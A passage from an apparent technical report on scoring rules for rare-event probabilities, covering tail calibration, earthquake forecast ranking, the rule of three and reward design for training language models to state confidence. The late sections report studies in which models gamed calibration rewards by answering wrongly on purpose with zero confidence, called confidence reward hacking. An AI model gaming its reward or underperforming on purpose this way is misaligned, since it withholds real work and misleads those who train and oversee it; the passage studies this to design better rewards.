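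Machine learning already had a proper scoring rule close to the symmetric one. Buja and colleagues derived it from the usual loss for boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers into a strong one. The penalty is √((1 − p)/p) if the event happens and √(p/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The weight function is proportional to (t(1 − t))^(−3/2), which near zero is the α = 1.5 case. Buja and colleagues did not recommend the rule. They considered the log score's reliance on extreme probabilities a known problem in fitting simple models, thought boosting's loss relied on them even more, and suspected that boosting works well despite its loss.

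A large α also gives forecasters more reason to investigate. In the coin-flipping problem of Neyman and colleagues, the weight function is the curvature R″, which determines how many times an expert flips a coin. Under the log score, the expert flips every coin about the same number of times, so the relative error grows as heads becomes rarer. With α = 3, their formula makes the number of flips proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of heads. The expert would then flip a one-in-a-million coin a thousand times as often as a one-in-a-thousand coin, and estimate both with the same relative precision.

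### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

When α is 1 or more, a report of exactly zero has an infinite expected penalty if the event is possible. This is a problem when comparing estimation methods, because some return zero when they find no failures. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by passing each method's estimates through a fitted formula before scoring them, but fitting the formula required the reference probabilities that the methods were meant to estimate.

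Parulekar and Liu instead changed the weight function to (t + ε)^(−α), where ε is a very small positive number. They call the result the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, after the Bregman divergence. A Bregman divergence is the expected loss from misreporting under a smooth proper rule. The shift has the same effect as adding ε to both the true and the stated probability before comparing them, so a report of zero counts as a report of ε.

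The penalty for an estimate of zero is then finite, but it depends heavily on the chosen shift. In Parulekar and Liu's tests at α = 2, the shift ε was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. An estimate of zero receives a penalty of about 3,000 for a one-in-a-billion event and about 30 million for a one-in-100,000 event. Halving ε would roughly double both penalties. A larger shift would distort comparisons between ordinary small estimates, so they suggest a default of one hundredth of the smallest probability under study, divided by the largest error factor of interest. The ranking of methods stayed stable when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

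The loss has two other settings: α, which sets the asymmetry, and γ, the rarity premium. The premium applies when averaging the loss over many events. Each event's loss has weight q^(α−2−γ), where q is the event's reference probability. With γ = 0, this weight cancels the factor q^(2−α), so a tenfold error counts about the same at any level of rarity. With γ = 1, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

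Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 and γ = 0 for a neutral comparison of methods. For overseeing the safety of a product, they suggest an α between 1.7 and 2.2, again with γ = 0. For auditing catastrophic risks, they suggest an α between 3 and 6 and a γ between 1 and 2.

At α = 3, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 100 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate, and at α = 6 it is about 350,000 times as large. Such settings suit an auditor who mainly fears false reassurance. But at α = 6, the penalty barely grows beyond a tenfold overestimate. Ignoring the shift and the premium, it rises only from 0.04998 for an estimate ten times too high to 0.05000 for one a thousand times too high. Merkle and Steyvers call a rule "practically non-strict" when it is strictly proper in theory but so flat over part of its range that very different reports get nearly the same score.

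### What a trainer can compute from outcomes

A developer might hope to use one of these losses as a training reward. When no reference probability exists, the reward would have to be computed from outcomes alone.

The weight function passes this test because its penalty formulas for "happened" and "didn't happen" contain only p. The shift also passes, as long as the developer chooses ε from the range of probabilities they care about. Dropping the terms of the Itakura–Saito loss that the forecaster can't affect leaves a score of ln p, plus 1/p if the event happens, where lower is better. Averaged over outcomes, this score ranks reports in the same order as the original loss.

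Calculating the weight q^(α−2−γ), which includes the rarity premium, requires the reference probability, except where α − 2 − γ = 0 and the weight is 1. Parulekar and Liu intend the weight for evaluating estimates against known answers. Replacing the reference probability with the forecaster's stated probability would not work. For example, dividing the Brier score by the square of the stated probability p gives a penalty of 1 when the event doesn't happen and ((1 − p)/p)² when it does, so the forecaster would do best by saying that every rare event is certain.

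Even when reference probabilities are available, the weight can change the best report for someone who is unsure of the answer. Parulekar and Liu show that the weighted loss is lowest when every estimate equals its reference value, but the earlier forecaster, who thought one in 100,000 and one in ten million equally likely, doesn't know that value. Under any proper rule without the extra weight, this forecaster's best report is the average, about five in a million, however large α is. With the weight, it falls to one in a million at α = 1.5 and γ = 0, and to about one in five million at α = 2 and γ = 1. The weight is meant to focus attention on the rarest failures, but here it would reward the forecaster for understating the risk.

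### Large penalties and noisy training

Under the outcome version of the Itakura–Saito loss, a model that outputs a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand scores 6.9 points better each time the event doesn't happen and about 999,000 points worse each time it does. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the lower answer scores 992 points worse per case on average. But in 37% of batches of a thousand cases, the event never happens and the lower answer scores better on every case.

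For a model that computes its report from a logit, a single outcome y (1 or 0) pushes the logit with a strength of ω(p) × p(1 − p) × (p − y). The weight function therefore acts as a learning rate that depends on the current report. For a model that says one in a million, the pushes are approximately:

| α | Upward push if the event happens | Downward push if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
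| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

In every row the upward push is a million times the downward one. Raising α makes both larger, which helps with the Brier score's vanishing training signal, but it doesn't make a typical outcome more informative. At α = 2, the developer would need a learning rate of around a millionth to keep a single event from moving the logit across the whole scale. Each case without an event would then lower the logit by only about a millionth.

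Developers often limit the size of training updates to keep them stable, but doing so here could make the model's reports less accurate. Suppose the true probability is one in a million and the developer caps the push from each outcome at 1,000. At α = 2, the average upward push from the event would be at most 0.001 per case, while the average downward push from cases where nothing happens would be about 1. The model's report would fall towards zero, even though the uncapped rule is proper. Under the log score, no single push exceeds 1, so the same cap would have no effect.

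Training on a reference probability q instead of the outcome y removes this noise, because every case then gives the average push directly. With outcomes alone, training must include enough cases for the event to happen, whatever weights the scoring rule uses.

### Ranking earthquake forecasts

Seismologists face a similar problem when they choose between forecasting models. They divide a region into small cells, and each model assigns every cell a probability of at least one earthquake above a given size. Most cells have no such earthquake. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examined how well different scores can rank these models. Its main example used a true probability of one in a thousand, comparable to estimates for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck.

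One score treats forecasters as gamblers who stake their probabilities against each other and share the winnings. Serafini and colleagues proved that it is improper with three or more forecasters, because each forecaster's reward depends on the others' forecasts. It is proper with two, but seismologists had also used it to compare each model with a common reference and then rank the models by the results, which makes it improper again. For example, if the true probability is 0.001 and the reference forecast is 0.004, a forecast of zero gets the best expected score.

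They then compared two forecasts, one in a thousand and one in three thousand, for 10,000 cells with the same true probability. The first implies about ten earthquakes and the second about three. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in average score excluded zero:

| Score, when one in a thousand is correct | No winner | Correct forecast wins | Wrong forecast wins |
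|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| Gambling score, against a reference five times too high | 67% | almost never | 33% |

Using a proper rule almost eliminated wrong conclusions about which forecast was better. But there were so few earthquakes that, when the lower forecast was correct, the Brier and log scores were both inconclusive about 85% of the time.

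The log score did better in the table because it favours the higher forecast from 12 earthquakes, whereas the Brier score does so from 13. Serafini and colleagues explain that the total count contains all the evidence when every cell has the same probability. Two forecasts therefore tie at a particular count, and the weight function can only change that count. Here they tie at 6.7 earthquakes under the Brier score, 6.1 under the log score and 5.5 under the Itakura–Saito loss.

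The tie point varies much more between scoring rules when the forecasts are further apart. Suppose one forecaster says one in a thousand and another says one in a million. After a million cases, they tie at about 500 events under the Brier score, 145 under the log score, 32 at α = 1.5 and 7 under the Itakura–Saito loss. If there were 100 events, "one in a million" would score better under the first two rules and "one in a thousand" under the other two. The observed rate would be one in ten thousand, which is a tenth of the first forecast and a hundred times the second.

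Serafini and colleagues also simulated earthquakes from a real five-year forecast for Italy, in which probabilities varied across 8,993 cells. A forecast that was a thousand times too low everywhere scored better than one that was four times too high under the Brier score, but worse under the log score. The usual formula for confidence intervals, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution, was unreliable for the Brier score in this setting. Serafini and colleagues recommend checking, before any data arrive, whether enough events are expected to tell the forecasts apart.

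## What outcomes can and cannot show about tail probabilities

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. One person thinks its failure rate is one in a thousand, and another thinks one in a million. A rate of p gives such a record a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Dividing one person's probability for the record by the other's shows how strongly it favours the lower rate:

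exp(n(p_high − p_low)) to 1.

Suppose an event's probability is either one in a thousand or far smaller. If the event doesn't occur in 1,000 independent trials, the evidence favors the smaller probability by only 2.7 to 1. After 3,000 trials without the event, the ratio is 20 to 1. Favoring one in a billion over one in a million by the same ratio takes about 3 million trials without the event.

A single failure is much stronger evidence than a single success. It multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by p_high/p_low, which is 1,000 when the two rates are one in a thousand and one in a million. If 3,000 clean trials have given odds of 20 to 1 for "one in a million", a failure on the next trial changes them to 50 to 1 against it.

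| Rates to tell apart | Clean trials for 20 to 1 | Chance of such a run if the lower rate is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 330,000 | 72% |
| 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 99.7% |

When two failure rates are far apart, the number of trials needed to tell them apart depends almost entirely on the higher one. When they are close, a run without failures that is long enough to reject the higher rate is unlikely even if the lower rate is right, so a tester has to count failures. A rate estimated from k failures has a typical relative error of about 1/√k, so measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million trials.

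### The rule of three

Often nobody has a second rate in mind, and the question is how high the failure rate p could be after n trials without a failure. The usual answer is the rate at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave this limit for series of more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it when their peers reported operations without complications.

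By this rule, a thousand queries without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 333. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million queries without a failure.

The limit can be far from any sensible estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits a textbook case in which a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients, and none has the reaction. The rule of three puts the limit at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. But if the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had the reaction, so the result is very weak evidence about which dye is safer.

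To give a probability for the next patient, a forecaster also needs a prior belief about the rate. A convenient kind of prior works like having already seen *a* + *b* patients, *a* of whom had reactions. After *n* more patients without a reaction, the probability for the next one is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). With *n* = 167, two standard priors meant to express ignorance, with *a* and *b* both 1 or both ½, give 0.59% and 0.30%. Winkler and his co-authors thought it more sensible to start from the old dye's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. Their prior gives 0.022% from the same data, 27 times lower than 0.59%.

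An AI system that has seen a thousand trials without a failure and puts the chance of failure at one in a million is likewise relying mostly on its prior. The prior may reflect real knowledge of how the process being tested works, but the thousand trials can't confirm that it does.

Reporting the upper limit to be safe can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate is at the rule-of-three upper limit, the chance that she had the disorder is about 2%. With Winkler and colleagues' estimate of one false positive in 14,000, it is about 5%. The higher, more cautious error rate makes the baby's illness look less likely. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of uncertainty, and using its average when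 someone needs the probability for the next case.

### Why a better scoring rule doesn't help

Scoring rules that put extra weight on small probabilities change how much a forecaster gains by being accurate, but they still score forecasts against the same outcomes. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per trial gets through a thousand trials without failing 37% of the time, and a system with a one-in-a-million chance nearly always does. When both systems have clean records, any scoring rule gives the same forecast the same score for either one.

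The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, generalizes this. For two fully specified hypotheses, a test based on the likelihood ratio, which we computed at the start of this section, detects the alternative at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, used the lemma to explain the results of an earlier simulation, which compared a correct forecast with one whose tails were too heavy. Scoring rules restricted to the tail seemed to get better at telling the two apart as the tail region became more extreme. The simulation kept the expected number of observations in that region at five, so a more extreme region came with a larger sample. Given the same samples, the ordinary log score was competitive with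 the specialised rules.

### Pooling different questions

A forecaster who can't repeat one event three million times might instead answer three million different questions, giving each event a probability of one in a million. If the events are independent and none of them happens, the rule of three still applies, but it now limits the average probability across the questions.

The average of a set of forecasts can be right even when every individual forecast is wrong. Suppose one event in a thousand has a true probability of one in a thousand, and the rest have a probability of one in a billion. The average probability is then almost exactly one in a million, so a forecaster who answers "one in a million" every time will look perfectly calibrated, even though each answer is off by a factor of a thousand.

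*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who tosses a coin before each forecast and then states either half or 1.5 times the correct probability of every sufficiently extreme outcome. The errors cancel, so the forecaster passes the pooled check.

Pooling questions works when the model makes the same error on all of them. If its small probabilities are all ten times too low, a large mixed set of questions will reveal the error, and multiplying every answer by ten will fix it. If its probabilities are too low for chemistry and too high for finance, evaluators have to sort the questions by subject first, and each subject then needs enough events of its own. Allen and colleagues suggest this kind of sorting, using information available when the forecasts were made.

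### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend instead to sort forecasts by what happened afterwards, because they take an interest in forecasts once a disaster has occurred. Lerch and colleagues mention the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the seismologists whom Italian prosecutors put on trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

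If only the cases where a yes-or-no event happened are scored, the Brier score is always (1 − p)², where p is the forecast probability, so the best forecast is always 100%. Scoring only the cases where the event didn't happen makes zero the best forecast.

Forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or a bank's losses, have the same problem. Here the forecaster gives a whole probability distribution, and a common way to grade it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. This takes the Brier score for the question "will the value be at most z?" and adds it up over every z. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, a second always gave the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it every time. Lower scores are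 better:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist does best on the extreme cases despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. When an outcome is very high, the random part has usually raised it, which an honest forecaster could not have predicted. For an outcome of 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2. Lerch and colleagues found that the effect disappears when outcomes are predictable enough, but rare disasters are seldom that predictable.

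Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome generally makes it improper. If the weight is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 otherwise, the forecast that scores best on average is the distribution of outcomes given that the outcome is extreme. A developer who reviewed a model's risk forecasts only after incidents would therefore favour a model that always predicted an incident.

The reweighted rules avoid this by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes and counting every case. Under a version of the CRPS restricted to thresholds above 1.64, the extremist again came last, scoring 0.575 against 0.019 for the long-run forecaster and 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. The rule gave the extremist a much worse score but barely separated the other two.

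### Tails beyond every threshold

A forecast of a quantity also implies probabilities for outcomes more extreme than any observed. These probabilities depend on how quickly the distribution's tail thins out. One distribution has a heavier tail than another if it extends to higher values, or if the ratio of its chance of exceeding x to the other's grows without limit as x increases.

Brehmer and Strokorb proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a wrong tail, even with unlimited data. If the forecaster could also report some distribution with a heavier tail than the true one, then under any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, some forecasts with the wrong kind of tail have expected scores arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

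The proof mixes a small share λ of H into the truth, giving the forecast F = (1 − λ)G + λH. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecasting F when G is true, with lower scores better. If F were true, a proper rule would score it at least as well as G, so

(1 − λ)S(F, G) + λS(F, H) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, H).

If H were true, no forecast would beat H, so S(F, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting this and rearranging gives

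S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty for forecasting F approaches zero as λ does. But however small a positive λ is, H dominates far enough into the tail, so F has a heavier tail than G.

For example, suppose the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x) under G and 1/(1 + x)² under H, and λ is 0.001. At x = 5, which is exceeded about once in 150 cases under G, the probabilities under G and F agree to within 0.4%. At x = 20, the probability is about one in 500 million under G and one in 440,000 under F. Yet the expected CRPS is 0.5 for the correct forecast and only 0.00000003 higher for the wrong one. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the wrong forecast is at most 0.001 nats.

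Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the true probabilities have a better expected score than any other forecast. But the difference can be arbitrarily small, so a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee that the forecast's tail probabilities are even roughly right.

Asking for a single number describing the tail, such as the largest possible loss, doesn't help either. Suppose one distribution has a maximum of 10 and another a maximum of 100. Any mixture of the two has a maximum of 100, however little of the second it contains. A scoring function that encouraged the right answer would have to favour "100" for every mixture and "10" only for the pure first distribution. But expected scores change continuously with the mixture, so the two answers would have to tie at some mixture, even though 100 is the right answer there. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the same argument rules out scoring functions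 for the standard measures of tail heaviness. Under mild conditions, these measures also can't be calculated from any finite list of quantities that can be scored.

Using several scoring rules at once does not solve the problem, even though one rule may penalize a forecast that another misses. Allen and colleagues showed this with the same inequality. Suppose a collection of rules always contained one that penalized a heavier-tailed forecast by at least a fixed amount ε. The bracket for that rule would have to be at least ε(1 − λ)/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. The collection's largest penalty for forecasting G would therefore be infinite whenever the true distribution H had a heavier tail than G. Such a collection could be used to check whether a tail was right, but not to rank two imperfect forecasts, which is what people mostly want scores for.

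### What the theorem leaves possible

It is still possible to score the probability of one fixed yes-or-no event, such as whether the value will exceed 20. The outcome is 1 or 0, and reporting the true probability gives the best expected score under squared error. Brehmer and Strokorb's first example of a quantity that can be scored, the average of a function of the outcome, covers this case. In the numerical example, about 1.3 million observations with none above 20 would favour G over F by 20 to 1. A smaller λ could hide the difference at 20, but only by moving it to higher values. The theorem concerns what happens beyond every threshold, which no single yes-or-no question covers.

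Whether a particular query makes a model fail is a fixed yes-or-no event, so the theorem doesn't prevent a model from learning to report one in a million for it, though the number of trials needed is an obstacle. The theorem matters more for forecasts of how bad the worst of a billion queries will be, which require assumptions about the shape of a tail. Even there, Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people usually want a less extreme quantity, such as a high percentile, and use the tail's shape only to estimate it. They also warn that even when a quantity can be scored in principle, the scores may vary so much that practical samples are too small.

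### Checking the tail directly

Average scores can miss errors in a forecast's tail, so Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail's calibration separately. They pick a high threshold t, such as 15 mm of rain in a day, and compare forecasts with outcomes in two ways.

The first is occurrence, or how often the outcome passes the threshold. The ratio of the number of times this happened to the sum of its stated probabilities should be close to 1. A ratio of 2 means heavy rain was twice as common as forecast.

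The second is severity, or how far past the threshold the outcome goes. If F(y) is the stated probability of an outcome no higher than y, each outcome above t gets a position

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose the forecast gave a 2% chance of more than 15 mm and a 0.5% chance of more than 20 mm, and exactly 20 mm fell. Then z is 0.75, because three-quarters of the forecast probability above 15 mm was for amounts between 15 and 20 mm. If the forecasts predict severity correctly, the values of z will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the forecast tails are too light.

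A forecast has *tail calibration* if it passes both checks in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome. Both are needed because a forecaster who understates every extreme probability by the same factor still gets the severity right, and another can have the correct exceedance rate on average while badly misjudging how far outcomes exceed t.

The diagnostic plot combines the two. For each u from 0 to 1, it shows the number of outcomes above t with a position of at most u, divided by the sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t. Good forecasts give a line close to the diagonal, and the line's height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. Plotting lines for several thresholds shows whether a fault gets worse further into the tail.

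Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model, so they gave zero probability to any amount that none of the runs reached. Two statistical corrections used the same runs but assumed different distributions of rainfall. Both looked well calibrated overall. The one with the lighter tail did about 1% better on the usual score, the CRPS, but it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain, where the other was much better calibrated.

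Even the better method failed some formal tests. Its severity was acceptable at 15 mm but not at 5 or 10 mm, and its occurrence ratio was doubtful at 15 mm (p = 0.04). The tests treated the observations as independent, but rainfall at neighbouring stations is not independent.

Hannaoui explains in *A Primer on Tail Calibration* that raising the threshold focuses the check on the events that matter but leaves fewer of them to check. The 15 mm threshold was roughly the 99.5th percentile, which leaves about 400 of the 81,548 cases. With a threshold exceeded once in a million cases, the expected number is 0.08. Hannaoui describes pooling cases across locations, with a separate threshold for each. This helps only to the extent that the locations share the same forecast errors.

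### Training for tail calibration

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, turned the diagnostic plot into a training penalty. The penalty is the average distance between the diagonal and a curve closely related to the plotted one. They multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the CRPS. If a model is flexible enough to represent the true distribution, the penalty doesn't change which forecast scores best on average, because the true distribution has no tail miscalibration. Real models are seldom that flexible, and the penalty then improves their tail calibration but makes them somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

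Wessel and colleagues used three-day-ahead wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations. They trained on April 2019 to December 2020, tested on the following fifteen months, and counted winds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. They compared the tail penalty with a simpler addition, a reweighted CRPS that counted only thresholds above 12.5 metres per second. The table gives the percentage improvement from each addition over training on the CRPS alone, with both at the same nominal strength. Negative numbers mean the forecasts got worse.

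| Model | Added to the loss | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Tail penalty | +65 | −187 | −4.8 |
| Simple linear model | Reweighted score | +45 | −14 | −0.1 |
| Neural network with a fixed distribution shape | Tail penalty | +2 | −16 | −0.1 |
| Neural network with a fixed distribution shape | Reweighted score | +49 | +10 | −0.1 |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | +57 | −42 | −1.0 |
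| Generative neural network | Reweighted score | +49 | +1 | −0.2 |

The 187% is a small loss in absolute terms, because the linear model's overall calibration was good to begin with, and the absolute gain in the tail was bigger. Still, the reweighted score achieved most of the penalty's improvement in the tail, or exceeded it, with a much smaller loss in overall calibration. The reweighted score is also a proper scoring rule, while the penalty is not. And because the penalty is a pooled measure, a model could reduce it by making errors that cancel.

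Wessel and colleagues also trained each kind of neural network 100 times on the CRPS alone, varying only the randomness in training. The networks with a fixed distribution shape had almost the same scores and overall calibration each time, but some had reasonable tails and others had terrible ones. A developer who trained one such network and checked only its score could not tell whether its tails were reasonable. Both additions to the loss reduced this variation. They helped most where the original tail was worst, and sometimes made good tails slightly worse.

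The threshold in this study was about the 97.5th percentile, so about one wind in forty counted as "extreme". Wessel and colleagues wanted to look at higher thresholds but didn't have the data. At one observation a day, 124 stations produce about 45,000 observations a year, so collecting ten winds of one-in-a-million strength would take about 220 years.

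## Training language models to state probabilities

The networks that Wessel and colleagues trained output a whole probability distribution, which a scoring rule can grade directly. A language model writes its probability as text, one token at a time. Developers therefore usually turn the scoring rule into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely:

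1. The model receives a question, reasons about it, and writes an answer followed by the probability that the answer is right, such as 0.8.
2. A program compares the answer with an answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program puts the stated probability and the outcome into a scoring rule and pays out the result as a reward.
4. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what the better-paid attempts contained.

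This method doesn't require anyone to know the true probability, but the model samples the number it states at random, like everything else it writes. To learn that 0.001 is a better report than 0.000001, the model must sometimes write each of them, and the difference in reward must be large enough to detect among the other differences between attempts.

### Paying for accuracy and calibration together

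Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a justified answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. If c is the stated probability and y is the outcome, the model earns

y − (c − y)².

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a reward of 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one when the model states a probability of 80%. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This increases with p, so the model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

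Damani and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated probability and averaged the gap between the stated probabilities and the share of right answers in each bin. This average is called the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

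| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate model to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

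On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered much more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, a model trained only for correctness and then prompted to do this analysis still had a calibration error of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for an RLCR model told to skip it.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. On those datasets, the model's probabilities for competing answers to the same question also tended to add up to more than 1, but they should total at most 1 if only one answer can be right.

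### Answering wrongly on purpose

The model in this setup controls whether the event happens, so it can always achieve perfect calibration by writing nonsense and giving it a 0% chance of being right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to do this, and its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero.

The payment for correctness has to outweigh that temptation. Under the Brier penalty, a payment of 1 is just large enough. Under the log score, no fixed payment is, because its penalties have no upper limit. With a payment of 1, the average reward for an honest report is

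p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative whenever p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero earns 0, so the model does better to give up on any question it has less than a 65% chance of getting right. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task, where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next. With the log score, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. The same reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, although accuracy was slightly lower than with the Brier penalty.

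Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find the problem in ordinary datasets, and call it confidence reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under different rewards and measured its accuracy on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and on DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems:

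| Reward if right / if wrong | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR: 1 − (1 − c)² / −c² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Double penalty: 1 − 2(1 − c)² / −2c² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log score: 1 + ln c / ln(1 − c) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Scaled log score: 1 + 0.19 ln c / 0.19 ln(1 − c) | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

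Under the double penalty, giving up is the better strategy when the chance of being right is below 50%. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model choosing which questions to abandon. Its responses included "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is a perfectly accurate report of a tiny probability but useless.

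This conflicts with the scoring rules designed for rare events. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward gives no incentive for deliberate errors only if the weight function, which sets how much weight a scoring rule gives each probability, has a finite integral near zero. Weights of t^(−α) meet this condition only when α is below 1. That excludes the log score and every rule that puts even more weight on small probabilities, including the Itakura–Saito loss.

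The restriction applies only to small chances of being right. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. The reward for a wrong answer resembles a Brier penalty when c is near 0 and the log score when c is near 1. A wrong answer scores about −5.9 at a stated confidence of 99.9% and −12.8 at 99.9999%. A developer could therefore reward a model for distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance of error from a one-in-a-million chance, without giving it a reason to answer badly. For safety, the chance of error usually matters more than the chance of being right. In practice, however, the reward produced only 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, against 53% for the plain correctness reward.

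The scaled log score in the table removes the incentive to answer wrongly as long as the model can't state a probability below 1 in 203. To keep this property when the lowest probability allowed is ε, the log terms can be multiplied by at most 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.19 for 1 in 203 and 0.072 for one in a million. Lowering the minimum to one in a million would therefore weaken the calibration part of the reward by a factor of only 2.6. Stating one in a million when the truth is one in a thousand would then reduce the reward by 0.0004 on average. That is about 400 times the Brier penalty, but still small compared with the reward of 1 for a right answer.

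### The smallest number a model can report

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to have the model answer first, then reward only the confidence it states afterwards. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this, which lets it use the log score without a separate reward for correctness. Training Llama-3-8B this way on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, cut its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 while its accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions that it hadn't trained on, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but on a set of common-sense questions it didn't improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after).

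Bani-Harouni and colleagues have their model report its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so the smallest report above zero means 10%. The log score gives an infinite penalty when a report of 0 is wrong, so they clip the reward by treating any probability below a small value ε as ε.

Clipping gives every report from zero to ε the same reward, so the model has no incentive to distinguish between probabilities in that range. With only eleven possible reports, the loss of detail starts well above ε. If ε were one in a thousand, the best report would be 0 for any true chance below about 2.2%. If ε were one in a million, that threshold would be about 0.9%. With either value of ε, a perfectly trained model would report 0 whether the true chance was one in a thousand or one in a million.

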